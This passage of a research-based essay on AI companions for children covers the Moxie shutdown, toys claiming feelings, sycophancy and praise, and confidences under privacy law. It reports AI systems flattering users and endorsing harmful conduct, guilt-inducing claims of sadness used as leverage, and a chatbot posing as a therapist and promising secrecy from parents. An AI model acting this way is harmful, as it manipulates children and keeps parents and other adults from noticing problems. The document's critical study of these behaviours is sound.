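One objection to firm endings is that they may be painful for a child who loves a companion. The best-known case is Moxie, a robot that Embodied sold as a companion. According to Gizmodo, it was for children aged 5 to 10 and needed the company's online services for its main features. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing and that it expected every Moxie to stop working, probably within days, according to Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024).

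Parents posted videos of children crying as they heard that Moxie would shut down. Longreads (2026) quotes one child who wailed "I don't want her to leave" and a parent who hoped the company would allow a couple of days to say goodbye. The children in these videos were clearly distressed, but nobody knows how widespread such distress was. When Yang and colleagues searched social media in August 2025, they found only 11 separate videos about the shutdown, although Moxie had reached tens of thousands of families. They showed four clips of distressed children to 72 US adults and asked who was responsible. The adults most often named the company, and many wanted robots that could keep some functions without its servers. The survey did not measure how the children fared afterward.

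Embodied sent parents a letter to help them explain the shutdown and offered OpenMoxie, a project for keeping the robots running without the company. Yang and colleagues consider this inadequate because it came at the last minute and was too technical for many families. In *Rip Moxie*, Jonas, Tanaka and Su (2026) analyzed the company's announcements and owners' online reactions and also concluded that the emotional and technical work fell to parents. They recommend that companies plan a robot's last interactions as carefully as its first ones.

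Moxie's case is a poor reason to let a companion try to keep a child talking at bedtime. A child who hears "Good night" can expect to talk to the dragon again tomorrow, while Moxie's owners faced losing the robot for good at a few days' notice. If anything, the case is a reason not to allow it, because a company that teaches a child that its robot needs them makes the eventual loss worse, and the company can't promise to stay in business until the child has grown up.

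The objection is stronger against sudden bans and cutoffs. Some of the Reddit users Namvarpour and colleagues studied supported protections for minors but had lost a companion that helped them cope. They wanted time to adjust and a replacement. A session limit can give a child time to adjust by ending predictably, such as after one last page of the story. If a child is describing something frightening when the time runs out, the companion should help the child reach an adult before it stops.

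Some endings seem easier to accept than others. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online companion communities, found that people reached closure more easily when they ended the relationship themselves and the ending was clearly final. People who thought a company's change might be reversible could get stuck trying to undo it. Children can also outgrow a robot gradually if it keeps working. Yang and colleagues describe a four-year study of 19 families with a reading robot. The children had outgrown it, but 18 families still had it and kept it charged and on display.

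## Claims to feelings, friendship and humanity

A toy that says it will be lonely at bedtime can make a child feel guilty only if the child half believes that toys get lonely. Companions encourage that belief by talking about themselves, and how children understand this talk depends on their age.

### Four kinds of statement

"I am a person" is a claim about what the companion is, "I feel sad" is about what goes on inside it, and "I am your friend" is about its relationship to the child. When a dragon in a story shouts "My egg is cold!", that is not a claim about the companion, as long as the child knows it's a story.

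| What the companion says | Likely understanding at 4 | Likely understanding at 8 | Likely understanding at 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am a person" | may believe it, especially from a voice or chat character | doubts it from a toy, could believe it from a chat character | usually knows better |
| "I feel sad" | takes it as true | often takes it as true, while knowing the toy is a machine | may or may not believe it, and may feel guilty either way |
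| "I am your friend" | accepts it, as from any playmate | accepts it and may expect loyalty | often accepts it in a looser sense |
| "My egg is cold!" in a story | can follow it as pretend if the story is clearly marked | understands it as pretend | understands it, though long role-play can blur the line |

These entries are estimates, and the ones for age 4 rest on the least evidence. *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) describes research in which 4- and 5-year-olds rarely thought that a robot dog had a body like a living animal's, but did think it could perceive things and had a mental life. In another study, 5-year-olds said that robots have no brains, while 7- and 11-year-olds said that robots have brains, though not quite human ones. So children don't simply grow out of seeing minds in machines. A review, *Child-robot relationship formation*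 (2019), concludes that children see robots as neither animate nor inanimate, and that younger children are more inclined to treat them as human.

"I am a person" is the easiest of the four claims to judge, because it is false and a company has no good reason to let a companion say it to a child. "I am your friend" is harder to judge. A child can reasonably call a stuffed rabbit a friend, and nobody needs to correct that. But when a companion calls itself a friend, the child may expect what friends normally offer, such as loyalty, and the company may be unable or unwilling to provide it.

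### The robot in the closet

Kahn and colleagues tested 90 children at the University of Washington, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a wheeled robot with arms and a head. A hidden operator controlled it. Robovie shook the child's hand, talked about coral, asked for help moving a ball, played a guessing game and asked for a hug. Then a second experimenter walked in during Robovie's turn to guess and said the robot had to go into the closet because nobody needed it anymore.

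Robovie objected that this wasn't fair. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie said that it did matter, that the remark hurt its feelings, and that it was scared of being alone in the dark. The experimenter put Robovie in the closet anyway, and another researcher interviewed the child for 50 minutes.

| Share of children who said so | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
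|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% | 77% |
| If Robovie said "I'm sad", I would need to comfort it | 83% | 93% | 67% | 81% |
| Robovie was right that stopping its turn was unfair | 90% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| It was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |

Every child thought it was fine to put a broom in a closet, and 98% thought it was wrong to do the same to a person. Their judgments about the robot, Robovie, fell between the two. Few children objected to people owning it (14%) or selling it (11%), so they didn't regard it as a person. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which counted an objection as moral only if the child gave a moral reason and believed the act would be wrong in other countries too. By that test, 31% of the children morally objected to putting Robovie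 in the closet, and 74% to putting a person there.

Only 43% of the 15-year-olds in the table said that Robovie had feelings, but 67% said they would need to comfort it if it said it was sad. So at least some of those who didn't say it had feelings still thought they would need to comfort it. For companions, this is the most important result in the table.

The experiment had no version in which Robovie went into the closet quietly, so nobody can tell how much the children's answers were due to its complaints rather than to its body, its conversation and the hug. The operator also made Robovie far more capable than a 2012 robot could be alone. At the end, an interviewer mentioned another child's idea that a person at a computer was controlling Robovie. Although this was true, 81% of the children rejected it.

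### Telling children what a robot lacks

If claims to feelings mislead children, a company could have someone correct those claims. Early attempts at this had little effect. Children who watched adults program a robot, or who controlled one themselves, still thought it had free will or saw it as a companion. Van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) suspected in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* that those explanations had addressed the wrong belief. Children see no contradiction in a robot that people built and that also has a mind, so telling them how it works doesn't change their belief that it has one.

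In an experiment at Dutch primary schools, researchers tested the effect of telling children directly what a robot couldn't think or feel. Each of 144 children aged 8 and 9 spent about 12 minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that behaved identically for everyone. An adult sitting beside the child interrupted 14 times. Half the children heard unrelated remarks on topics such as fairy tales and soccer. The other half heard that Nao had no favorite color, didn't care about losing and couldn't be happy or sad. At one point the adult turned Nao to face the wrong way, and it kept talking.

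On a scale from 1 to 5, children's belief that Nao could think, choose and have emotions averaged 3.53 after the unrelated remarks and 1.60 after the explanations. Some of that drop may have come from children repeating what they had just heard, but ratings of how human Nao seemed, which overlapped less with the explanations, also fell from 3.53 to 2.22. Trust fell from 4.33 to 3.89. Closeness, measured with statements such as "Nao is a friend", fell from 3.89 to 3.75, which wasn't a statistically significant difference.

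Later experiments complicate this result. In *The wizard and I* (2022), van Straten, Peter and Kühne let some of 168 children aged 7 to 10 see that a person was operating the robot, and had the robot describe itself to some of them. Neither changed how close the children felt to the robot or how much they trusted it. But *Transparent robots* (2023) reports an experiment with 276 children aged 8 to 10 in which both closeness and trust fell when a robot told children that it was a machine and lacked human psychological capacities. Children may be influenced more by what a robot says about itself than by what an adult says about it, though the experiments differ in other ways too.

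I would not treat closeness as the measure of success, and

 a child who loves a toy while knowing that it feels nothing hasn't been deceived. The more important outcome is whether the child would still give in when the toy claimed to be sad, and none of these experiments measured that.

Part of the demonstration would also fail with current toys. The adult showed that Nao couldn't hold a real conversation by asking the child to answer "pizza" to a question about fries and pancakes, and Nao had no suitable reply. A toy running on a language model would have one. An adult today would have to explain that a toy can talk this well without there being any reason to think it has feelings, which is much harder for an 8-year-old to understand.

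### Reminders for teenagers

Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, tested a similar disclosure with 284 pairs of US parents and children aged 11 to 15. Everyone read two conversations about a student whose classmates had ignored their ideas. In one, the chatbot said "I care" and "I've got your back no matter what happens." In the other, it mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings and gave similar advice in a more impersonal tone.

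Among the young people who expressed a view, 67% preferred the first chatbot, 14% preferred the impersonal one and the rest liked both equally. Parents were twice as likely to choose the impersonal one (29%). The young people also felt closer to the first chatbot (3.62 against 2.83 out of 5) and trusted it somewhat more (3.95 against 3.64). Those who preferred it had worse family relationships and more anxiety, on average, than those who preferred the impersonal one. The study can't show whether these problems came before the preference, but it suggests that claims of caring appeal most to the young people who most need support.

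Kim and colleagues conclude that both styles seemed similarly helpful, because the difference wasn't statistically significant. But the average helpfulness ratings were 4.29 and 3.88, a wider gap than for trust, so the impersonal style may well seem less helpful. The two chatbots also differed in much more than the disclosure, and the participants only read the conversations.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes an experiment, not specifically about children, that varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. Relationship-seeking AI raised every measure of attachment, and attachment peaked when the AI was moderately relationship-seeking. A company therefore can't assume that toning down a companion's most gushing lines will make users less attached.

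New York and California require some chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo doubt that these reminders reduce attachment, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, a summary of their February 2026 opinion paper. People in relationships with chatbots generally know they aren't talking to a person. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't a person who could tease them or tell the whole school, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone and, in extreme cases, could contribute to suicidal thinking.

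Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument is strongest for a lonely 15-year-old who chose a companion knowing that it was AI, and much weaker for a 6-year-old who was given a talking bear and never knew what it was. Neither group needs to be told in the middle of a crisis that the companion is AI. A short explanation when the child first uses the toy, and an honest answer whenever the child asks, would avoid most of the harm the two researchers describe.

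Namvarpour and colleagues suggest why reminding users that a companion is an AI has limited effect. In their account, a relationship with an AI feels mutual because the companion responds to what the user says, seems to share a past with the user and comes across as a particular person. A reminder challenges only the last of these, since the companion still answers at once and remembers details such as the name of the user's dog.

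### How a claimed feeling becomes a lever

When a child refuses to buy a volcano game and a talking dragon says "That hurts my feelings," the child's decision about a game becomes a decision about whether to hurt someone. Most children have learned to stop doing things that hurt people, and the quickest way to stop is to agree to buy the game.

Between people, it is often fair to say that a refusal hurts. A friend's hurt is a real reason to reconsider, and children learn kindness partly by hearing about it. But a friend who claimed to be hurt by every "no" would soon lose credibility, or the friendship. A company can have its AI companion claim to be hurt as often as is profitable, and the child has no way to check whether the claim is true. The tactic also works best on considerate children, which makes it especially ugly.

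Philosophers dispute whether an AI system could ever feel anything, and Freire and colleagues caution against inferring such capacities from fluent language alone. That dispute doesn't justify the dragon's line, because its maker has no evidence that the dragon minds about the volcano game and would be using the line for its effect on the child.

Claims of happiness are less coercive than claims of sadness, but they can still put pressure on a child. Miko 3 told a tester that their chats "make me so happy." The remark contains no request, but a child who believes it has reason to think that stopping the chats would take the happiness away. A company that wants to avoid this problem should drop claims of happiness as well as claims of sadness.

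Kahn and colleagues raise a serious difficulty with this. A robot that puts up with anything might teach a child to order others about, while a robot that objects, as Robovie did, claims qualities that it doesn't have. They offer no easy answer, but a companion can object without claiming to suffer. For example, it can say, "I don't play games where we call each other names, because that hurts people," which sets a limit and gives a true reason.

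### What parents and experts judged risky

*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with parents and people with a background in developmental psychology, who read excerpts from real conversations. Eleven Character.AI users aged 13 to 21 donated 253 chat logs, from which the researchers chose eight excerpts. After five pilot interviews, the researchers spoke to eight parents and 13 experts, usually for two to three hours each. They assigned four excerpts to each participant in the main study.

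Participants were fairly relaxed about using AI to vent or get everyday advice, but many became uneasy when the character acted as if it wanted a bond. One parent accepted advice that a friend or a Google search might give, but not an AI forming an emotional connection with her child. Another participant disliked a chatbot "taking on human emotion and acting like it actually has it." Some saw lines such as "you are just like me" as a way to draw users in. They also worried when the character, rather than the young person, moved a conversation toward intimacy.

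Parents tended to react to single events, such as one flirtatious line, while experts looked for patterns, such as a teenager spending several hours a day with a character. Both approaches are useful here, because a company can easily find and remove a single message in which a companion claims to be sad, but it needs a record of many conversations to see that a child has begun taking care of the companion.

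The participants suggested that an introduction explain that the AI has no emotions and isn't a real person, and that the AI show care while keeping some emotional distance. These are the considered opinions of a small group recruited online, about users aged 13 and over. They don't show which conversations did harm or what is suitable for a 5-year-old.

### Dolls, imaginary friends and a dragon with an owner

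There is a good case against making these limits too strict. Children comfort dolls, invent companions and grieve for lost rabbits, and these attachments give them practice at caring for someone. Van Straten and colleagues point out that imaginary companions and treasured objects still matter to children of 8 and 9, which may be why their participants felt close to Nao even after learning that it felt nothing. Several participants in Yu and colleagues' study likewise compared teenagers' romantic role-play to playing with dolls or writing fan fiction.

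A cold device might also be useless. A child who dislikes a reading robot won't read with it, and some ethicists argue that a robot must form some bond with a child to help at all. MIT Media Lab's *Making new robot friends* acknowledges that some studies find children learn more from human tutors than from robots, so warmth has its limits as a teaching method. But a device can be warm without claiming to have feelings. The attentive dragon robot at the Boston preschool won children's trust by looking at whoever was speaking. Even the caring chatbot in Kim and colleagues' experiment said some kind things without claiming any emotion, such as "That sounds really frustrating." Neither chatbot in that experiment was both warm throughout and honest about itself, so researchers could usefully test a companion that is.

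Some go further and argue that children are engaged in pretend play, so nobody is deceived. Kahn and colleagues discuss a version of this argument by the psychologist Herbert Clark, who compares robots to characters in a play. Audiences care about King Lear without believing that the actor has lost a kingdom. On this view, a child who comforts a sad dragon is playing along.

Some children surely are pretending when they say a toy has feelings, but the evidence suggests that many aren't. Rachel Severson asked 7- and 10-year-olds about a robot dinosaur called Pleo, a stuffed dog and other things. Whenever a child said that one of them could feel, for example, she asked whether the child had to pretend that it could. Children said they were pretending about the stuffed dog but not about Pleo. A talking plush dragon looks like the stuffed dog but behaves more like Pleo, so its maker can't assume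 that children will only pretend it has feelings.

Even a child who is pretending has less control over this game than over a game with a doll. The child decides when a doll is sad and when it cheers up. The talking dragon's sadness comes from software that a company controls, and the dragon can act sad just when the child wants to stop playing or refuses a purchase.

The dragon's appeal differs from one in a play or picture book when it is addressed to one child, it concerns that child's own behavior, and the company gains if the child gives in. Outside authorship alone isn't the problem, because picture books and puppet shows also have authors who want to be paid. In *Peter Pan*, Peter even asks the children in the theater to clap to save Tinker Bell's life. But they lose nothing by clapping, the theater has already sold the tickets, and the play ends whether or not a particular child joins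 in.

This gives a workable boundary for in-story speech. A dragon may weep because a knight stole its egg, and the child may comfort it by finding the egg. The dragon shouldn't weep because the child wants to go to bed, or because the egg costs two dollars. If a child asks "Are you really sad?", the dragon should step out of the story and say no, it's a toy and was only pretending to be sad. Companies could also put Severson's question to children who have owned the toy for a month. If most of them say they don't have to pretend, the company can't defend the dragon's tears as make-believe.

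## Praise, flattery and encouragement

Even a companion that says nothing about its own feelings can make false claims about the child. It might call every drawing a masterpiece or take the child's side in every quarrel. These are examples of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Praise is harder to limit than sales pitches because children need encouragement, and a companion that withheld it would be a poor teacher and unpleasant company.

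### How training can reward agreement

Companies usually build a chatbot's language model in three stages. The model first learns to predict text, then trains on example conversations. In the third stage, people compare pairs of replies and choose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and supplies the scores for reinforcement learning. If people tend to choose replies that agree with them, the reward model gives those replies higher scores.

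Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in comparisons of replies that the AI company Anthropic had collected. They described the replies by 23 features and estimated how well each predicted which reply people chose. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the best predictors. People also favored truthful replies, so they weren't simply rewarding flattery.

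*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically that training can magnify a slight bias. In the paper's idealized model, training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e* raised to the power β*r*, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the reply's score, and β sets how strongly training favors high scores. Suppose a child shows a chatbot a wrong sum, and before training the chatbot would agree 30% of the time and correct the child 70% of the time. If agreeing scores one point more than correcting, the trained chatbot will agree 54% of the time when β is 1 and 76% when β is 2. If correcting scores higher, training will instead make the chatbot correct the child more often.

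On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that flattered users so noticeably that the company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which probably weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, and the users who tried the update liked it. A toy company that judges its dragon by how much children like it could miss the same problem.

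More recent research attributes less of models' sycophancy to human approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training. Once trained on example conversations, the models already had sycophancy scores at least 92% as high as after the final stage, training on people's preferences. The final stage raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

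*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two behaviors that may have different origins. Models trained only to predict text already leaned toward an answer suggested in the question. But they mostly kept their answer when the user objected, while every model with further training gave in more often. A child who shouts "No, it isn't!" after a toy gives the right answer is making this kind of objection.

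Two other findings matter more for companions than the dispute over stages. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta placed a profile of the user directly before the user's message. Across 14 models, this raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The profiles were synthetic, but a companion with stored memory adds similar information to every conversation. The researchers also trained a small model with an automated judge that emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy, which a companion's maker is likely to ask for. That model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than one whose judge played those values down.

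The people who rate AI replies are usually adults. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) argues that these adults' preference for comfort and ease determines what counts as helpful for a child. An adult may reasonably want a coding assistant to follow instructions without arguing, but a 9-year-old learning fractions needs an assistant that will disagree with them.

### How to measure it

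The simplest test is to ask a model a factual question, object to its correct answer and count how often it changes that answer. This test doesn't separate the effect of pressure from uncertainty, because a model that only slightly preferred its answer is easier to sway. Yao and colleagues therefore first measure how strongly the model prefers each answer, then compare answers it preferred equally strongly.

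Agreement is also often correct. If a child says that seven eights are 56, the companion should agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues first label the user's claim with a category such as valid, invalid, contested, or based on faith or values. They then rate the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. They count agreement only when the claim called for correction or qualification. Their automated grader matched the majority of human judges on 275 of 299 replies.

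A test for children should also cover replies that pass over a child's error and carry on from there. *TD-DPO* (2026), which concerns conversations with autistic children, counts these replies as sycophantic too, and found that general-purpose models often gave them while praising the wrong answer. Testers should also vary what the model is told about the user. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) found that models gave more suitable answers to children's questions when their instructions gave the user's age as 7 to 11. A company that tests only with the age supplied could miss how its chatbot treats a child using a parent's account.

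### Taking the user's side

In the best-known measurements, Cheng, Lee and colleagues at Stanford (2026) gave 11 models three sets of prompts for *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. The first set contained 3,027 general requests for personal advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly, all from writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful acts, including deceitful and illegal ones.

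The models endorsed users' conduct 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean 49 percentage points. The Reddit community endorsed none of the 2,000 writers while the models endorsed 51%, and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero. On the general questions, people endorsed the user 39% of the time, and the gap was 48 points. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful acts.

Most replies took no explicit position, and the rates exclude them. On the general questions, a typical model gave a clear verdict only about 885 times. Counting the excluded replies in other ways didn't change the pattern. The models are dated, though. They included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and testing ended in August 2025, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint.

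A model can endorse a user's behavior while sounding neutral. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on what such replies do to people.

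| Experiment | People | Increase in feeling in the right | Drop in willingness to repair the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined quarrel, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% | 21% |
| Live chat about a real quarrel | 800 | 25% | 10% |

In the live chat, people described a past conflict to a version of GPT-4o with hidden instructions to treat their behavior as either justified or unjustified. Those who had talked to the flattering version afterward rated themselves less willing to apologize, improve matters or change something about themselves, but they trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Neither a warm tone nor knowing that the reply came from an AI changed the effect on people's judgment. So reminding a child "I'm only a toy" would probably not protect them from bad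 advice about a friend.

Almost certainly no minors took part, since Cheng and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online research panel for adults, and the mean age was 38. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference could come from the critical version making people humbler. The researchers measured intentions and did not check whether participants apologized to anyone.

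The effect on children could be larger or smaller. A 7-year-old is still learning when to apologize, but a parent or teacher often insists on it. A 15-year-old is more likely to settle a quarrel without an adult, so flattery from a companion is a greater risk at that age. Flattery may also be hard to give up. Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* that most people given a choice of AI styles preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better.

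### What praise does to children

Psychologists have studied praise from adults for much longer. *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (Mueller and Dweck, 1998) reports six studies of fifth graders. In the first, 128 children solved some puzzles and were told that they had scored well. Some were also told that they must be smart, and others that they must have worked hard. The next puzzles were much harder, and the children did badly. Those praised for being smart gave up sooner and enjoyed the puzzles less than those praised for effort. They also cared more about performing well than about learning.

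Dweck's later essay *The Perils and Promises of Praise*, published by ASCD, describes the same pattern in children from age 4 to adolescence. However, in a 2017 preprint, Li and Bates reported three studies with 624 children aged 10 to 12, in which praise for intelligence did not harm performance. "Praise effort, never ability" is therefore a weak basis for a strict rule. A toy could also easily follow this advice and still flatter a child, for example by saying "You worked so hard!" about a sum the child did in two seconds.

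Brummelman and colleagues (2014), in *That's Not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, first found that adults give more inflated praise to children with low self-esteem, apparently to cheer them up. They then asked 240 children aged 8 to 12 to copy van Gogh's *Wild Roses*. A "professional painter" gave each child inflated praise ("incredibly beautiful"), plain praise ("beautiful") or none, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Praise Hurts*.

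The children then chose what to draw next, knowing that they would make more mistakes on the harder pictures but also learn more. After inflated praise, children with low self-esteem chose fewer hard pictures, while children with high self-esteem chose more. The researchers suspect that the word "incredibly" sets a standard that insecure children are afraid they won't meet, but the British Psychological Society points out that the experiment doesn't show why these children avoided the challenge. In 2017 Brummelman and others followed 120 families and found that children whose parents inflated their praise tended to have lower self-esteem later. The study was observational, so other differences between the families could explain the result.

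A companion could easily give inflated praise to the children most likely to be harmed by it. When a child says "I'm bad at drawing", a model trained to be supportive will tend to answer that the child is amazing, much as the adults did. If it stores the remark, it may give that child extra praise from then on. Nobody has tested whether "incredibly" has the same effect coming from a toy as from a painter. Until someone does, companies can leave the word out with very little downside.

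### When a machine's encouragement helps

In a small 2017 experiment, Park and colleagues had children solve puzzles with a robot that acted like another child. One version of the robot behaved as if effort leads to success, and the other was neutral. Children who played with the first version afterward expressed more belief in effort and tried harder on a difficult puzzle. The robot had no beliefs about effort, but practice does make many puzzles easier. The experiment didn't show whether the children were still trying harder a month later.

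Machines can also encourage children without flattery, by asking questions and responding to their answers. In a 2022 paper, Xu and colleagues described a trial in which 117 children aged 3 to 6 heard a story from either an adult or a voice agent, with or without questions along the way. The questions improved the children's understanding, and the agent's questions had benefits similar to the adult's. They also got children to talk more about the story.

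A tutor that is too obliging can harm older students. Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students an ordinary chatbot, a version that offered hints, or no AI while they practiced math. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored higher in practice, but on a later exam without it they did worse than students who had practiced without AI. The version with hints largely avoided this. *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning*, a survey study, similarly found that learners who saw their AI tutor as sycophantic reported more dependence on it and less autonomy, while those who felt challenged reported the reverse. The survey can't show whether these perceptions came before or after the differences in dependence and autonomy.

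### Five questions about encouragement

Encouragement and manipulation can have the same aim and even use similar words. To help tell them apart, a company can ask five questions about any line its companion might say.

| Question | Brushing teeth | A drawing the child calls perfect | A quarrel with a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose interest does it serve? | the child's | the child's, unless the praise is there to win another visit | the child's, if it takes the friendship into account |
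| Could the companion tell the child its purpose? | yes, "so your teeth don't hurt" | yes for a specific comment, no for praise every child gets | yes for advice, no for agreeing in order to be liked |
| Can the child refuse without penalty? | yes, if the companion stays friendly | yes, if the child can ignore a suggestion | yes, if the child can stay angry for now |
| Can a parent see it? | yes | yes | yes for a young child, perhaps only a summary for a teenager |
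| Does it give true reasons? | yes, brushing helps prevent decay | only if the companion knows something about the drawing | only if it admits that it has heard one side |

A toy that cries until a child brushes their teeth gives the child a false reason to brush and penalizes refusal. A parent who says "no story until you've brushed" also penalizes refusal, but has the authority to do so. The toy can repeat the parent's rule but shouldn't add penalties of its own.

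A plush dragon without a camera can't see a child's drawing, so anything it says about the drawing's beauty is made up. "Tell me about it" is honest and probably more interesting to the child. A chatbot that can see the picture might remark that the wings seem to be moving and ask how the child did that. A delighted 4-year-old who calls a drawing perfect doesn't need a correction, since nothing depends on it, but a 12-year-old about to enter the drawing in a competition may want to know that the hands look odd.

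If a child hid a friend's shoes after being left out of a game, the companion can say that being left out hurts and then ask how the friend felt on finding the shoes gone. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person significantly less often, so testers could begin by checking whether the companion mentions the friend. But the companion shouldn't automatically take the friend's side, because urging the child to apologize would be worse than flattery if the friend has been bullying the child for weeks.

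### When parent and child disagree

The questions are easiest to answer when parent and child want the same thing. In the interviews by Yu and colleagues, parents worried that companions would promote values that conflicted with their family's beliefs, for example about sexual identity or politics. Many also wanted to be notified about a wide range of sensitive topics, while the developmental experts preferred to alert adults only in a crisis.

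Suppose an 8-year-old in a religious family says that God isn't real and wants the companion to agree, while the parents want it to encourage prayer. Requiring the companion to give true reasons helps more here than asking whose interest it serves, because parent and child disagree about what is good for the child. The companion has no reason that would settle whether God exists, and it shouldn't pretend to have one for either side. It can say that people believe different things, that the child's family prays before dinner, and that the child could ask Mom why prayer matters to her. It shouldn't say that God will be disappointed, or that the child is clever for seeing through religion.

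Diet involves both values and facts. If a 10-year-old from a vegetarian family wants chicken at a party, the companion can explain that this is a family rule and suggest talking to a parent. It should not claim that chicken is poisonous. If the child is allergic to peanuts and wants a peanut cookie, the companion should try hard to talk the child out of it.

A harder case is a parent who asks the companion to praise a healthy child for eating less. The parent has approved the praise and can see it, but the company should refuse because the praise could harm the child. Parents pay for the product, and a companion that does whatever they ask puts pleasing the customer ahead of the child's interests.

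Letting parents see a child's conversations with a companion can do harm when the child asks about confiding in a teacher. If a child says that something at home is frightening and asks whether to tell a teacher, the companion should encourage the child to do so, even if the parent has told the toy that family matters stay in the family. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes a bill that would stop companions from discouraging children from taking safety concerns to an adult. But if the child fears the parent, showing that parent the conversation could put the child in danger.

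Parents should be able to see the companion's rules, but not necessarily every conversation. A company can tell all parents in advance that its toy encourages frightened children to talk to a trusted adult, including one outside the family. The toy will sometimes misunderstand. If it mistakes a complaint about bedtime for fear, the child may mention it to a teacher, who can quickly clear up the mistake.

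## Confidences, memory and secrecy under US privacy law

A companion can steer a frightened child toward a trusted adult only if the child has told it about the fear. Companies make it easy for children to confide in companions. Suppose a talking dragon asks a seven-year-old about the worst part of the school day, and the child says that two friends, Maya and Leo, wouldn't let them play. The software stores a note, and the next evening the dragon asks whether Maya and Leo were nicer. The child is pleased that the dragon remembered and says more.

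What a child confides becomes persistent memory, meaning information from earlier conversations that the companion uses in later ones. The companion might use it to ask questions a kind aunt might ask, but a company could also use it to sell ("Maya and Leo would love to see your volcano game") or to win an argument about bedtime. The child doesn't know how long the information is kept or who can read it.

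Secrecy makes this worse because it keeps adults who might notice from finding out. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) alleges that chatbots on Character.AI encouraged children to hide content from their parents. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist when two consumer groups tested it: "Anything you share here stays just between you and me."

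### What children tell robots

In 2011 Cindy Bethel and colleagues tested whether preschoolers would give up a secret to a robot as readily as to an adult. Children aged four to six played follow-the-leader with an adult and with a small humanoid robot. The lead investigator told each child a secret and asked them not to share it. During a break in the game, the child was asked five questions designed to draw out the secret. The children seemed about as willing to tell the robot as the adult, but the statistical comparison was inconclusive.

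That experiment measured whether children would break a promise about the investigator's secret, not whether they would describe their own troubles. A 2022 study by Abbasi and colleagues at the University of Cambridge came closer to testing that. In it, 28 children aged 8 to 13 each spent about 45 minutes with a Nao robot that asked about their week and asked questions from standard questionnaires on mood and anxiety. The children and their parents also answered questionnaires online. Among the children with the most signs of poor wellbeing, the answers given to the robot were more negative than those given online. These children may have found it easier to be honest with the robot than on a form, but the study did not compare the robot with a friendly human interviewer, and 28 children is a small group to divide by wellbeing.

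What a companion calls itself could also affect what children tell it. Anagnostaki, Wright and Papathanasiou asked 5- and 6-year-olds in 2013 whom a puppet would tell various things. The children expected the puppet to tell secrets only to its friend, but they made no such distinction for ordinary information. If children apply the same rule to themselves, a toy that says "I'm your friend" is presenting itself as someone to tell secrets to.

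*Deception, Secrets, Children, and Robots* (Kory Westlund and Breazeal, 2015) discusses children who told secrets to robots during research and the privacy and trust questions this raised. The children may not have known who else was listening. When a hidden person operates the robot, a stranger also hears the secret, and when the robot is a commercial toy, what the child says goes to a company's servers.

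Researchers know much less about what happens when the machine uses what it has learned. *The Robot Who Knew Too Much*, a Disney Research paper on robots that bring up private information about a child, notes that many studies have examined how adults trade privacy for personalization, but few have examined how children do. In a workshop with six families, parents and children differed on what kinds of information they were comfortable with a home robot collecting, and parents sometimes adopted the child's view when the child gave a good reason.

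### How COPPA applies to a talking toy

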